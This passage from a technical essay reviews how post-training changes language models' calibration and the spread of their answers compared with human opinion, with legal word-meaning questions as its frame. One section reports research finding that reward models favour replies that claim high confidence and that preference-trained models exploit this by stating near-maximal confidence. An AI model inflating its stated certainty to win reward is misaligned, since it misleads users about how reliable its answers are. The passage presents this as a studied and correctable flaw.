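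A tendency to say "no", like the one in the moral dilemmas, would be a different problem, because it would affect answers whatever the model had learned about the word. It would make every category look narrower when the question is "Is this a vehicle?" and wider when the question is "Is this excluded from the vehicles?" But in the insurance disputes, post-training pushed some models towards "no" and others towards "yes", so no single correction would work for all of them.

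## Does post-training harm calibration and the match with the spread of public opinion?

Critics of post-training often complain both that it makes models overconfident and that it stops their answers from dividing the way people's do. Sharpening could cause both problems, but a model can have one without the other. For example, it might get 90% of chemistry questions right when it is 90% confident, yet give "yes" a probability of 0.98 on a question where only 70% of people say yes. The evidence on confidence comes mostly from exam and trivia questions, which have correct answers, while the evidence on how answers divide comes mostly from opinion surveys, which don't.

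### Confidence on questions with a right answer

The best-known early comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, to test GPT-4 before and after post-training. It compared the probability the model gave each answer letter with how often that letter was right. The base model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely, but the post-trained model's matched much less well, and the expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074. Both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in the exams OpenAI tried, so post-training had not made GPT-4 less knowledgeable.

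GPT-4 is an old model, and few outsiders had access to its base version. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) made the same comparison on MMLU with six pairs of open models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Accuracy, base → chat | Calibration error, base → chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
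| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

Every chat model was right more often than its base model but worse calibrated. The average calibration error rose by 15.8 percentage points. The rise was still 13.1 points when the chat models got the same plain prompt as the base models, without the chat template, so most of the harm comes from post-training rather than the format. The smaller Gemma is an extreme case, with an error of 0.42. A model that was right 58% of the time and always put all its probability on its chosen answer would have the same error.

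Chat models usually answer in sentences, though, and can word the same answer differently, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 tests on mathematics, trivia and factual questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, while many chat models were overconfident.

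Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on log loss, which pretraining minimises. Suppose a model is 70% confident on questions that it gets right 60% of the time. If an answer counts only as right or wrong, its loss is 0.696 nats per question, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce that to 0.673. Pretraining should find this easy improvement, provided that the model can estimate how likely each answer is before it starts writing. They prove that a perfectly calibrated model is one that no adjustment of this kind can improve. They assume, plausibly but without proof, that pretraining finds these improvements.

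Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so calibration could survive it. Preference training and reinforcement learning use other objectives, and the theory gives no reason to expect calibration from them. Nakkiran and colleagues checked this on three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated than a version that also had DPO, which was clearly miscalibrated. This comparison covers only one base model, but it separates instruction tuning from preference training, which most paired comparisons combine.

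Reasoning before answering also disrupted calibration, as the theory implies, because a model can't predict the result of a long calculation in advance. But reasoning doesn't necessarily make models overconfident, since base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when it made up only a modest share of the 50 samples.

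*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested LLaVA and Qwen-VL models on questions about pictures before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened. But results for recent text models quite consistently show worse calibration after post-training, although the size of the loss varies a great deal.

### Can chat models say how sure they are?

The usual reply to the GPT-4 result is that chat models can also state their confidence in words, and do so rather well. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat on trivia, school science and common misconceptions. They estimated each model's implicit confidence from how often it repeated an answer over ten samples, then compared that with the confidence it stated when asked.

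Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than repeated sampling, often with half the error, but much depended on how the researchers asked for it. On the science questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.22 with repeated sampling, 0.20 when it gave one answer with a percentage, and 0.06 when it gave four guesses with a probability for each. Claude 1's error was 0.22 with repeated sampling, 0.27 with one answer, and 0.15 with four guesses. Tian and colleagues compare the improvement from asking for several guesses to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

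These figures compare the confidence a chat model states with the confidence estimated from its own samples. They show that the chat models of 2023 could give usable confidence estimates, but they don't rule out harm from post-training. Tian and colleagues could compare Llama 2 70B with its base version, and they found that RLHF generally made the token probabilities less well calibrated.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked both base and chat models for percentages, and their results are much less encouraging. The calibration error, averaged over the six pairs, was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the chat models. Their test was harder because they asked about each of the four options in turn, including the three wrong ones. Since only one option in four is correct, a model that always replied "90%" would have an error of 0.65, which is only slightly worse than the chat models'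 average.

The error depended partly on who appeared to have given the answer. When the researchers moved the same answer from the model's turn in the conversation to the user's, the error in stated percentages fell by 0.18 on average. Asking a chat model "how sure are you?" after it has answered is therefore a poor way to get an accurate figure. Tian and colleagues asked for several answers with probabilities, so the model didn't have to rate an answer it had already given.

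### Rewards that favour confident replies

Reward models may be one cause of overconfidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took good and bad replies from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and made two copies of each. To each copy they added a score out of 10 for the writer's confidence, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the reply was good or bad.

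Reinforcement learning can easily exploit such a preference. If stating a high number adds 0.5 to the reward regardless of the answer, a model can gain that 0.5 on every question by always claiming to be sure. Leng and colleagues examined two pairs of models, one trained with PPO and one with DPO. The versions without preference training stated a wide range of confidence levels, while the preference-trained versions mostly stated levels near the top of the scale.

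Ordinary preference data rarely includes requests for a confidence score, so a reward model gets little chance to learn when a high score is justified. Leng and colleagues added pairs in which the high-confidence version is preferred if the reply is good and rejected if it is bad. When Llama 3 8B was trained with a reward model retrained on these pairs, its calibration error on grade-school mathematics was 6.4 points lower than after standard PPO, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. So this bias comes from the reward model's training data, and developers can correct it without giving up preference training.

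Training on checkable tasks has a simpler flaw. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and a confident error costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer and changed the reward to

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a long-established way of grading forecasts. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

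p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Not every scoring rule has both properties. If log loss replaced the Brier score, an answer with an even chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19 on average. An answer that was certainly wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0, so the model would do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

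Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B with each reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs for two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on the same task and six others.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error |
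|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| Scoring-rule reward | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, calibration error fell to 0.37 on HotpotQA, the training task, and rose to 0.46 on the other tests. These errors almost exactly match the shares of questions the model got wrong, as happens when a model's stated confidence is close to 100% on every answer. On both sets of tests, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The error fell on HotpotQA because the model answered more questions correctly, not because its stated confidence became better at indicating which answers were right.

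The scoring rule nearly eliminated the error on the training task, where it lowered accuracy by one point, and about halved the error on the other tests. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward and also uses confidence that the model states while reasoning. These results come from a small model and don't show how many developers of large chat models use such rewards, but they do show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models overconfident. The base model was badly calibrated here. Base models' good record applies to their probabilities and samples, not to percentages they write out.

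### Opinion surveys before and after post-training

On opinion surveys, the early evidence also favoured base models. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. Compared with base models, models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of these models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, put approval of Joe Biden at over 99%. Its answers had moved towards those of certain groups but no longer reflected the disagreement within those groups.

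Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, looked at the loss of disagreement more directly. They compared several models before and after post-training on two datasets and measured how spread out the answers were with entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p,

which is zero when all the probability is on one answer and highest when every answer is equally likely. On both datasets the base models were closer to people's answers and had higher entropy. The post-trained models put most of their probability on one or two options.

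However, high entropy can produce a good score without any information about public opinion. In the first section's example, always answering 50–50 beat the chat model. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* acknowledges this and attributes some of the base models' advantage to entropy and some, tentatively, to a real resemblance to public opinion.

Newer paired tests help separate the two. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) had models read one person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, and predict that person's next answer.

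| Model | Log loss, base → chat | Accuracy, base → chat |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50 → 4.10 | 42.1% → 40.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.74 → 4.35 | 41.1% → 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 → 1.76 | 41.6% → 39.4% |

A loss of 1.50 means the model typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 22%, and a loss of 4.10 means less than 2%. Yet Gemma's accuracy fell by less than two points and Qwen's by half a point. For these two, log loss seems to have risen mostly because the models became too certain of much the same guesses. Llama's accuracy fell slightly more, but its log loss rose far less. Binz and colleagues' results on Psych-201 did not separate overconfidence from worse guesses in this way.

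The same study also measured calibration, counting a model as right when it predicted what the person chose. On five datasets of human choices and other uncertain outcomes, the chat versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base models in all ten comparisons. So the loss of calibration isn't limited to factual questions. As in Psych-201, though, the models were given each person's earlier answers, which may favour base models.

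### Which stage removes the spread?

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) compared the base model Llama 3.1 70B with the successive Tülu 3 versions that the Allen Institute for AI made from it. Each model received a short description of a real respondent to the World Values Survey, with details such as age, country, religion and trust in others, and predicted that person's answer. The 10,000 predictions covered six questions in twelve countries.

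To measure spread, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's, so that 1 is a perfect match. To measure the overall distance between the two distributions, she used Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the answer scale by which responses would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|,

where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of people and of model answers at or below step k.

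| Version | Accuracy | Spread (1 = human) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Almost all of the loss of spread came with instruction tuning. DPO restored a little of the spread, and reinforcement learning barely changed it. In the calibration tests on Mistral, by contrast, the version with only instruction tuning did fairly well, and DPO made calibration worse. The models and tests differ too much for a firm conclusion, but the loss of calibration and the loss of spread may have different causes. That would make sense if instruction tuning keeps a model calibrated to its own training data, since example replies written for an assistant don't necessarily contain the public's range of opinion.

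The size of the effect is uncertain. Ziaei took each model's most likely answer for each respondent, so the spread reflects how much the answers changed from one description to another, not how the model divided its probability for any one description. The base model's spread was 22% larger than the human spread, and its prompt had a different format. The 95% intervals for the Wasserstein distances overlap, at 0.42 to 0.66 for the base model and 0.55 to 0.87 after instruction tuning. Accuracy is weak evidence either way, because always giving each question's most popular answer scores 52.6%, better than every version in the table.

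Unbalanced training examples can worsen the loss of minority views. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, chose Pew questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, disagree. They built training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0% to 100% of the examples. Then they trained three base models using five sequences of supervised training, DPO and a reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO.

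On questions that the training covered, models from all five sequences sided with the better-represented group more often than that group's share of the examples. The excess was smallest for sequences that ended in GRPO. Some of it comes from scoring only the likeliest answer, since a model that had learned a 60–40 split perfectly would still give the larger group's answer every time. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared full answer distributions. The effect was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. Because the models were built for this experiment, the results show how an imbalance can grow, but not how large it is in any released chat model.

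### Where chat models match people better

The largest exception is *SimBench*. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other judgments. Their distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, known as total variation distance (TVD), and their score compares the model with a blind guess that divides its probability evenly:

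score = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, even split)).

On the first section's invented item, where 70% of people say yes, a base model's 0.62 would score 60 and a chat model's 0.98 would score −40. (In practice Hu and colleagues average the denominator over each dataset, because an evenly divided public would make it zero.)

Chat models with more than 10 billion parameters generally scored higher than their base versions. Qwen2.5 72B rose from 13.3 to 27.6, and OLMo 2 32B rose from 15.9 to 19.8 in its DPO version. The highest score was 40.8, from the chat model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Small chat models scored lower than their base versions. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored −21.4 after post-training, much worse than a blind guess.

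Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities for the answer letters, but asked the chat models to write out what percentage of people would choose each option. They justify this difference with a test in which chat models did much better with written estimates than with probabilities. The comparison is fair for choosing the best available tool, but it can't show that post-training brought a model's probabilities closer to the spread of people's answers. The other paired studies suggest that post-training usually doesn't do this.

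Post-training improved the match on questions where most people gave the same answer and worsened it where people were divided. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that chat models are better at following the instruction to predict a group, but their answers are too concentrated. Sharpening should produce this pattern, as the comparison of cars and canoes in the first section showed.

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) helps explain why asking in words makes such a difference. A model's written percentages match the spread of human opinion more closely than its token probabilities, which reflect the model's own answer. A chat model may therefore be able to report that the public is split 70–30 and still answer "yes" nearly every time it is asked the question.

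A chat model may also describe a split in public opinion without being asked. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) compared Llama 2 with its chat version on disputed yes-or-no questions. The base model mostly took one side, which varied between samples. The chat version more often presented both sides, and its answers varied less. A survey that measures only variation between samples would count this as a loss, even though someone who reads a single reply learns more about the disagreement.

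### What this means for questions about words

A judge can't infer from a model's good calibration on MMLU that its probability of "yes" resembles the share of people who would say yes. Exam questions have correct answers, so a model's uncertainty about them reflects missing information. But people divide about evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle, so even a model with complete information about English speakers should give about a 50% chance that the next person will say yes.

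Suppose a developer used the scoring-rule reward to train two models on questions about what counts as a vehicle, including many on which 70% of people say yes. The first model's answer key holds the majority's answer, so its reward on those questions would be highest for a stated confidence near 100%. The second model's key holds the answer of a randomly chosen person, so its reward would be highest at 70%. Both models would be perfectly calibrated against their own keys, but only the second would report how people divide. Repairing calibration in the usual way, with one correct answer per question, could therefore widen the gap between a model and ordinary speakers on contested words.

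The loss of spread makes it more likely that Judge Newsom got matching replies because the chatbots' answers vary little, and not because the public is nearly unanimous. But not every finding from the opinion surveys applies to word meanings. The models' drift towards the views of liberal and educated respondents may reflect subjects on which raters and developers have strong views, and few of them have strong views about the meanings of ordinary words.

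ChaosNLI, one of the 20 datasets in *SimBench*, is much closer to ordinary meaning than the surveys are. It records how many people think that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it includes many items on which they disagree. Comparing base and chat models on those items alone, using both letter probabilities and written percentages from each model, would test how well they match speakers' judgments without involving political opinions.

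## Could the gap come from how the models are questioned?

A researcher can measure whether a model counts a canoe as a vehicle in at least five ways, and each can give a different figure for the same model. Some of these methods suit base models and others suit chat models, so part of any gap between the two may come from how they were measured.

### Five ways to read a judgment

Many of the comparisons so far used the probability of the first answer token. The researcher ends the prompt where the answer should begin and looks at the probabilities the model gives for the next token. Purushothama and colleagues, for example, added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", then did the same for "no". This gives a graded figure from a single run, and it works for both base and chat models as long as the next token is the answer. But a base model may continue with another question instead,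 and a chat model may open with "Based on the policy".

A second method compares the probabilities of whole sentences, such as "A canoe is a vehicle" and "A canoe is not a vehicle". The score of a sentence s with tokens t₁ to tₙ is

log P(s) = Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁).

Scoring a sentence by its probability doesn't require the model to follow an instruction, which suits base models. But the score also depends on the sentence's length and on whether people bother to write such things. Dividing by the number of tokens is the usual correction for length, and it can change the result a good deal. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of sentences that differ in one form. On pairs about how to address someone by name, the models preferred the standard form 15% of the time by total probability and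 32% of the time by probability per token.

Repeated sampling means asking the question many times and counting the replies. It suits chat models because it uses the text they write, including hedges and refusals, and their replies are usually in a usable form. But it needs many samples. If a model answers yes with a probability of 0.98, ten replies will all be yes 82% of the time, so ten queries usually can't distinguish it from a model that always answers yes.

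The researcher can also ask the model what percentage of people would say yes. This favours chat models, because it requires understanding an unusual request and answering with a number. In the 2023 insurance survey, each participant also guessed how many of 100 volunteers would agree with them, so a model's percentages could be compared with people's guesses as well as with the real split.

The fifth method lets the model reason in writing before it answers. This also favours chat models, since many of them have had training on long solutions. The probability of a yes is then an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

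p(yes) = Σ p(r) × p(yes | r).

Once a model has written "so a canoe counts as a vehicle", the probability that it answers yes is close to 1, even if half of its other attempts would have ended in a no. A researcher who checks this probability after only one such text therefore learns almost nothing about how often the model answers yes or no across attempts, and has to sample many texts.

### Asking about language and measuring it

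Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) was the first systematic comparison between asking a model about language and measuring the probabilities it assigns to text. One of their four experiments tested plausibility, which is fairly close to ordinary meaning, using 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". In the direct test, they compared the probabilities the model gave to "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". In the other tests, they asked the model which word was more likely to come next.

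In all four experiments, the direct measure nearly always did at least as well as the questions. The two agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge.

Five of the six models Hu and Levy tested had gone through instruction tuning, and one of those five had also gone through reinforcement learning, so a single post-trained model's answers can differ from its measured probabilities. Hu and Levy didn't test any chat-based models or put worked examples in their prompts, and they suggest that examples might improve the answers.

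Later work found that part of the result reverses in larger models. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared sentence probabilities, while models with 70 billion or more did better when the researchers asked them about the sentences.

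The two methods still gave quite different answers. Song and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and found a value of about 0.25. Suppose each method is right on 90% of pairs. They would then agree on 82% by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.25 means that they agree on 86.5%. Both methods would mostly be right, but only about a third of one method's mistakes would also be mistakes of the other.

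Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's answers reveal its own probabilities in particular. The answers don't seem to, since they predicted the probabilities of its base or post-trained counterpart about as well as the model's own. So when a judge asks a chat model about "landscaping", the reply is not a report of how that model would use the word in running text.

Asking has an even larger advantage in some recent models, at least on unusual wording. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) covers how emphasis changes meaning. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" rules out other gifts to the teacher, while "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" rules out other people who got a book. In 17 post-trained models, with 600 million to 35 billion parameters, sentence probabilities always did better than chance, and in the smaller models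 they did better than asking. But in the Gemma 4 models with 12 billion parameters or more, asking which of two sentences was better outperformed sentence probabilities by a wide margin.

Pasternak thinks this is because models rarely emphasise a word without a cue, so the odd style interferes with the sentence probabilities. To test this, he replaced capitals and boldface with random strings of symbols. Accuracy fell under both methods, but proportionally more for sentence probabilities. If post-training narrows a model's style, sentence probabilities in paired comparisons may therefore understate how well a chat model handles wording it would not produce itself. Pasternak tested no base models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

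*Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) still prefers token probabilities, citing Hu and Levy. Pasternak proposes that token probabilities and direct questions test different abilities, roughly like speaking and understanding. This fits an older disagreement about ordinary meaning. Sentence probabilities reflect what people write, so they are closer to the evidence in a text collection, while a direct question is closer to a survey. The Ukrainian test shows that these two kinds of evidence can give different results. Many of the models' errors on phrases borrowed from Russian involved a few expressions whose nonstandard form dominates everyday usage, yet two native speakers, when asked, nearly always identified the standard form. A comparison with survey answers should therefore use direct questions, with sentence probabilities as a second measure.

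### When the first token is not the answer

Judging a chat model's answer by its first token can be badly misleading. Suppose a model begins its reply with "Based" 90% of the time, "Yes" 6% and "No" 4%. A researcher who looks only at "Yes" and "No" and rescales them to add up to 1 will record that the model answers yes 60% of the time. But if four-fifths of the replies that begin with "Based" end in a no and the rest in a yes, the model answers yes only 24% of the time.

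Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that first-token probabilities don't match the written answers of instruction-tuned models. To deal with this, Song and colleagues added "My answer is" after the question and measured the probabilities of what came next. Purushothama and colleagues similarly ended their standard prompt with "Final answer is:".

Purushothama and colleagues also read all of the replies, about 1,240, from the base version of Llama 70B. The first token matched the written answer in 1,217 replies and was wrong in ten, and the rest had no clear written answer. In one of the ten, the model repeated the words "yes or no" before answering no, so its first token was "yes". This is reassuring, but Wang and colleagues' warning is about instruction-tuned models, not base models. Misreading the chat version's answers would probably have added noise and lowered its correlation with people.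 This problem is therefore unlikely to explain why Llama 70B matched people more closely after post-training, and it may even have hidden part of the gain.

### Other ways to tilt the comparison

The chat template is an obvious difference, because base models usually don't have one. On Psych-201, it worsened the predictions of instruction-tuned models in all three families that Binz and colleagues tested, most of all in Qwen3, so using it would have exaggerated the base models' advantage. A template can also understate that advantage, as it may have in the word-similarity test of Linhardt and colleagues, where only the post-trained models received text around the bare word. Leaving the template out is the better test of what post-training did to the weights, but it doesn't show what chatbot users get, since they always go through a template.

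Worked examples matter more to base models, which have no other training in what kind of answer to give. A test without examples, like the one in the insurance study, probably understates how well base models agree with people. Giving examples only to the base model would unfairly favor it, because examples also carry information about how people answer. InstructGPT's forecasts of consensus on the insurance disputes improved when it was given a few examples. In Psych-201, each participant's earlier responses work much like examples, which may be one reason base models do so well there.

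A model's answer can depend more on the order of the options than on their content. Babarytskyi and colleagues showed models each pair of sentences twice, as options A and B and then in the reverse order. They define order consistency as the share of pairs on which the model picks the same sentence both times. It would be 0 for a model that always picks the same letter and about 0.5 for one that guesses at random. Ten of the 19 models scored below 0.05, including a base model with 12 billion parameters, while an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion picked the same sentence about two-thirds of the time.

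They conclude that the answers of such models measure only a preference for a position. That goes too far, because their accuracy score averages the two orders. Let c be the model's preference for the right sentence, in log odds, and b its preference for option A. The two measurements are then

m₁ = c + b and m₂ = c − b,

and their average is c. With c = 0.5 and b = 3, the model picks A both times and its order consistency is zero, but the average still favours the right sentence. This could explain a model that had the third-highest accuracy when asked, although it was consistent on fewer than one pair in five. A study that uses only one order loses this information. Since base models seem to have the stronger position preferences, it will usually understate them.

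A tendency to say yes can raise or lower a model's score, depending on the items. On the insurance disputes, a model that always said "covered" would match the majority more often than not. On a list of things that mostly aren't vehicles, a model that always said yes would usually be wrong. A constant lean toward yes affects log loss but not correlation. Asking both "Is a canoe a vehicle?" and "Is a canoe something other than a vehicle?" would reveal the tendency, but many models also have trouble with negation, so people should answer both versions too.

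Temperature controls how random a model's replies are. At 1, the model samples from its own probabilities, and at 0, it always picks the most likely next token. If a researcher samples a base model at 1 and a chat model at 0, the chat model will seem to have lost all its variety, regardless of what post-training did. If both are sampled at 0, a real difference in variety won't show up in the replies.

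Refusals and hedges come mostly from chat models. Counting them as errors understates agreement with people, but dropping them can overstate it, because a model is more likely to hedge on contested items. Unusable replies from base models raise the same scoring problem. In the insurance survey, people could answer "can't decide", but the models' prompts offered only two answers. A chat model inclined to hedge on a case that divided people might have agreed with them more than its forced answer suggests.

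The last problem is that survey items may have been in the training data. Of the 15 models Purushothama and colleagues tested, 14 could have been trained on the insurance disputes, judging by the dates they list. Only GPT-2 is too old. Training on the items would probably raise a model's agreement with people. It would probably help the chat model more if post-training makes stored answers easier to draw out, or the base model more if the prompt closely reproduces the original text. New items avoid the problem. Hu and Levy, for instance, included 222 sentences from news articles that were too recent to be in their models' training data.

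### Does softening the chat model's answers close the gap?

Temperature is also useful as a diagnostic. For a yes-or-no question, a temperature T divides the log odds of a yes:

ln[q′ / (1 − q′)] = (1/T) × ln[q / (1 − q)].

In the first section's example, where 70% of people say yes, a temperature of 4.6 would turn the chat model's 0.98 into 0.70. A match on one item is uninformative, because some temperature above 1 will turn 0.98 into any given figure between 0.5 and 0.98. Over many items, though, a single temperature can make all the answers less extreme but can't change their order. If it removes the gap between a chat model and its base, post-training only made the answers more extreme, whereas a remaining gap means that post-training changed the judgments.

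Suppose that 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% of people say yes to four items. Chat model A ranks the items correctly but is far too certain. Chat model B gives probabilities of 20%, 70%, 40% and 90%, swapping the middle two.

| Invented chat model | Probabilities of yes | Log loss as measured | Log loss at the best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: too certain | 0.004, 0.16, 0.97, 0.9998 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
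| B: too certain, with two items swapped | 0.004, 0.97, 0.16, 0.9998 | 1.34 | 0.60 |

Model A reaches the lowest possible loss here, 0.53, at a temperature of 4. Model B does clearly worse even at its best temperature, about 6, because it disagrees with people about which of the two middle items fits the word better. Adding a constant to the right-hand side of the formula would also correct a general lean towards yes or no. The researcher has to fit the temperature and the constant on some items and test them on others, and should do the same for the base model, which may be too uncertain.

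Binz and colleagues didn't run this test on Psych-201, but some of the gap there would remain, because adjusting the temperature doesn't change which answer is most likely and so can't restore the lost accuracy. On the World Values Survey, a suitable temperature would probably remove most of the gap for Gemma, whose accuracy barely fell. The insurance results already include a similar correction, since R² is calculated from a fitted line, and most of the post-trained models still scored higher.

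### A fair comparison

A test that avoids these problems could go as follows.

1. Choose a chat model and the exact base model from which its developer made it, and run both at the same numerical precision.
2. Write new items, including contested ones, and survey about 100 people on each. Give people and models the same wording and the same options, including "can't decide".
3. Run both models with and without the same worked examples, and run the chat model with and without its template. Choose any prompt wording on separate practice items, so that neither model benefits from a lucky choice.
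4. Present the options in every order, ask positive and negative versions, and average the log odds for each item.
5. Read the probabilities of the answers, then sample complete replies at a temperature of 1 and check by hand, for both models, that the two methods agree. Count refusals separately.
6. Report majority agreement and log loss before and after fitting a temperature and a constant for each model, with intervals that reflect the number of items.

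No major paired study described so far meets all of these conditions.

| Study | Same prompt for both models | Same way of reading answers | Guard against misread first tokens | Separates spread from judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purushothama and colleagues | yes | yes | hand check of one base model | partly, with a fitted line |
| Linhardt and colleagues | no | yes | not needed, reads activations | yes, ignores confidence |
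| Binz and colleagues | yes | yes | scores the response inside a transcript | partly, with accuracy |
| Shapira and colleagues | in a repeat test | yes | leaves out pairs that give permitted answers too little probability | partly, with correlation |
| *SimBench* | no | no | chat models write out percentages | no |

The two studies with the strongest evidence for base models, on Psych-201 and on strategic games, handle the prompt format well, so it can't explain their results. But the questions in the insurance study are closer to what a judge would ask. Purushothama and colleagues have published that study's code and results, so other researchers could easily add most of what it lacks: worked examples, a hand check of the chat models' replies, and a fitted temperature for each model.

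## How does preference training change the probabilities of answers?

Preference training can make a model give the same answer almost every time to a question that divides its raters, even when the reward model represents their disagreement perfectly. This follows from what the training maximises.

### The objective and its solution

RLHF rewards a model for replies that score well and charges it for drifting from the model it started as, usually the instruction-tuned version. Write π for the trained model's probabilities, π₀ for the starting model's, and r(y) for the reward model's score of reply y. Training looks for the π that maximises

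average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The KL term is zero if the probabilities haven't changed and grows as they move away from the starting ones. The number β sets the price of drifting. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, derives the solution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Each reply's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. To check that this is the best possible π, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result back into the objective, which becomes

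β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second costs nothing only when π equals π*.

With just two possible answers, Z cancels:

odds of "yes" after training = odds before × exp(reward gap / β).

DPO is designed to reach the same solution. It treats β times the change in log odds as the reward gap and adjusts the language model until these implied gaps fit the raters' choices. The arithmetic below therefore applies to both methods.

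### From 70% of raters to 99.99% of replies

The rewards come from the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the gap between two scores is the log odds that a rater prefers the higher-scoring reply:

share who prefer "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)).

If 70% of raters prefer "yes", the gap is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Suppose the starting model already matches the raters, giving "yes" a probability of 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3. With β at 1, training multiplies these odds by 7/3 once, which raises the probability to 0.84. With β at 0.5, it multiplies them by 7/3 twice, which gives 0.93. With β at 0.1, it does so ten times, and the odds reach about 11,000 to 1, a probability of 0.9999.

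The raters answered honestly, and the reward model captured their 70–30 split exactly. The result is extreme because the objective in effect counts the raters' preference 1/β times, on top of the starting model's own probabilities. Measured against the same 70–30 public, the log loss rises from its minimum of 0.61 to 0.68, 0.84 and 2.80 in the three cases.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1. In its example, the starting model gives two replies equal probability, and 80% of raters prefer one of them. After training with a β of 0.1, the model produces the preferred reply 99.9999% of the time.

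The starting point matters too, as the next table shows for the same 70% of raters.

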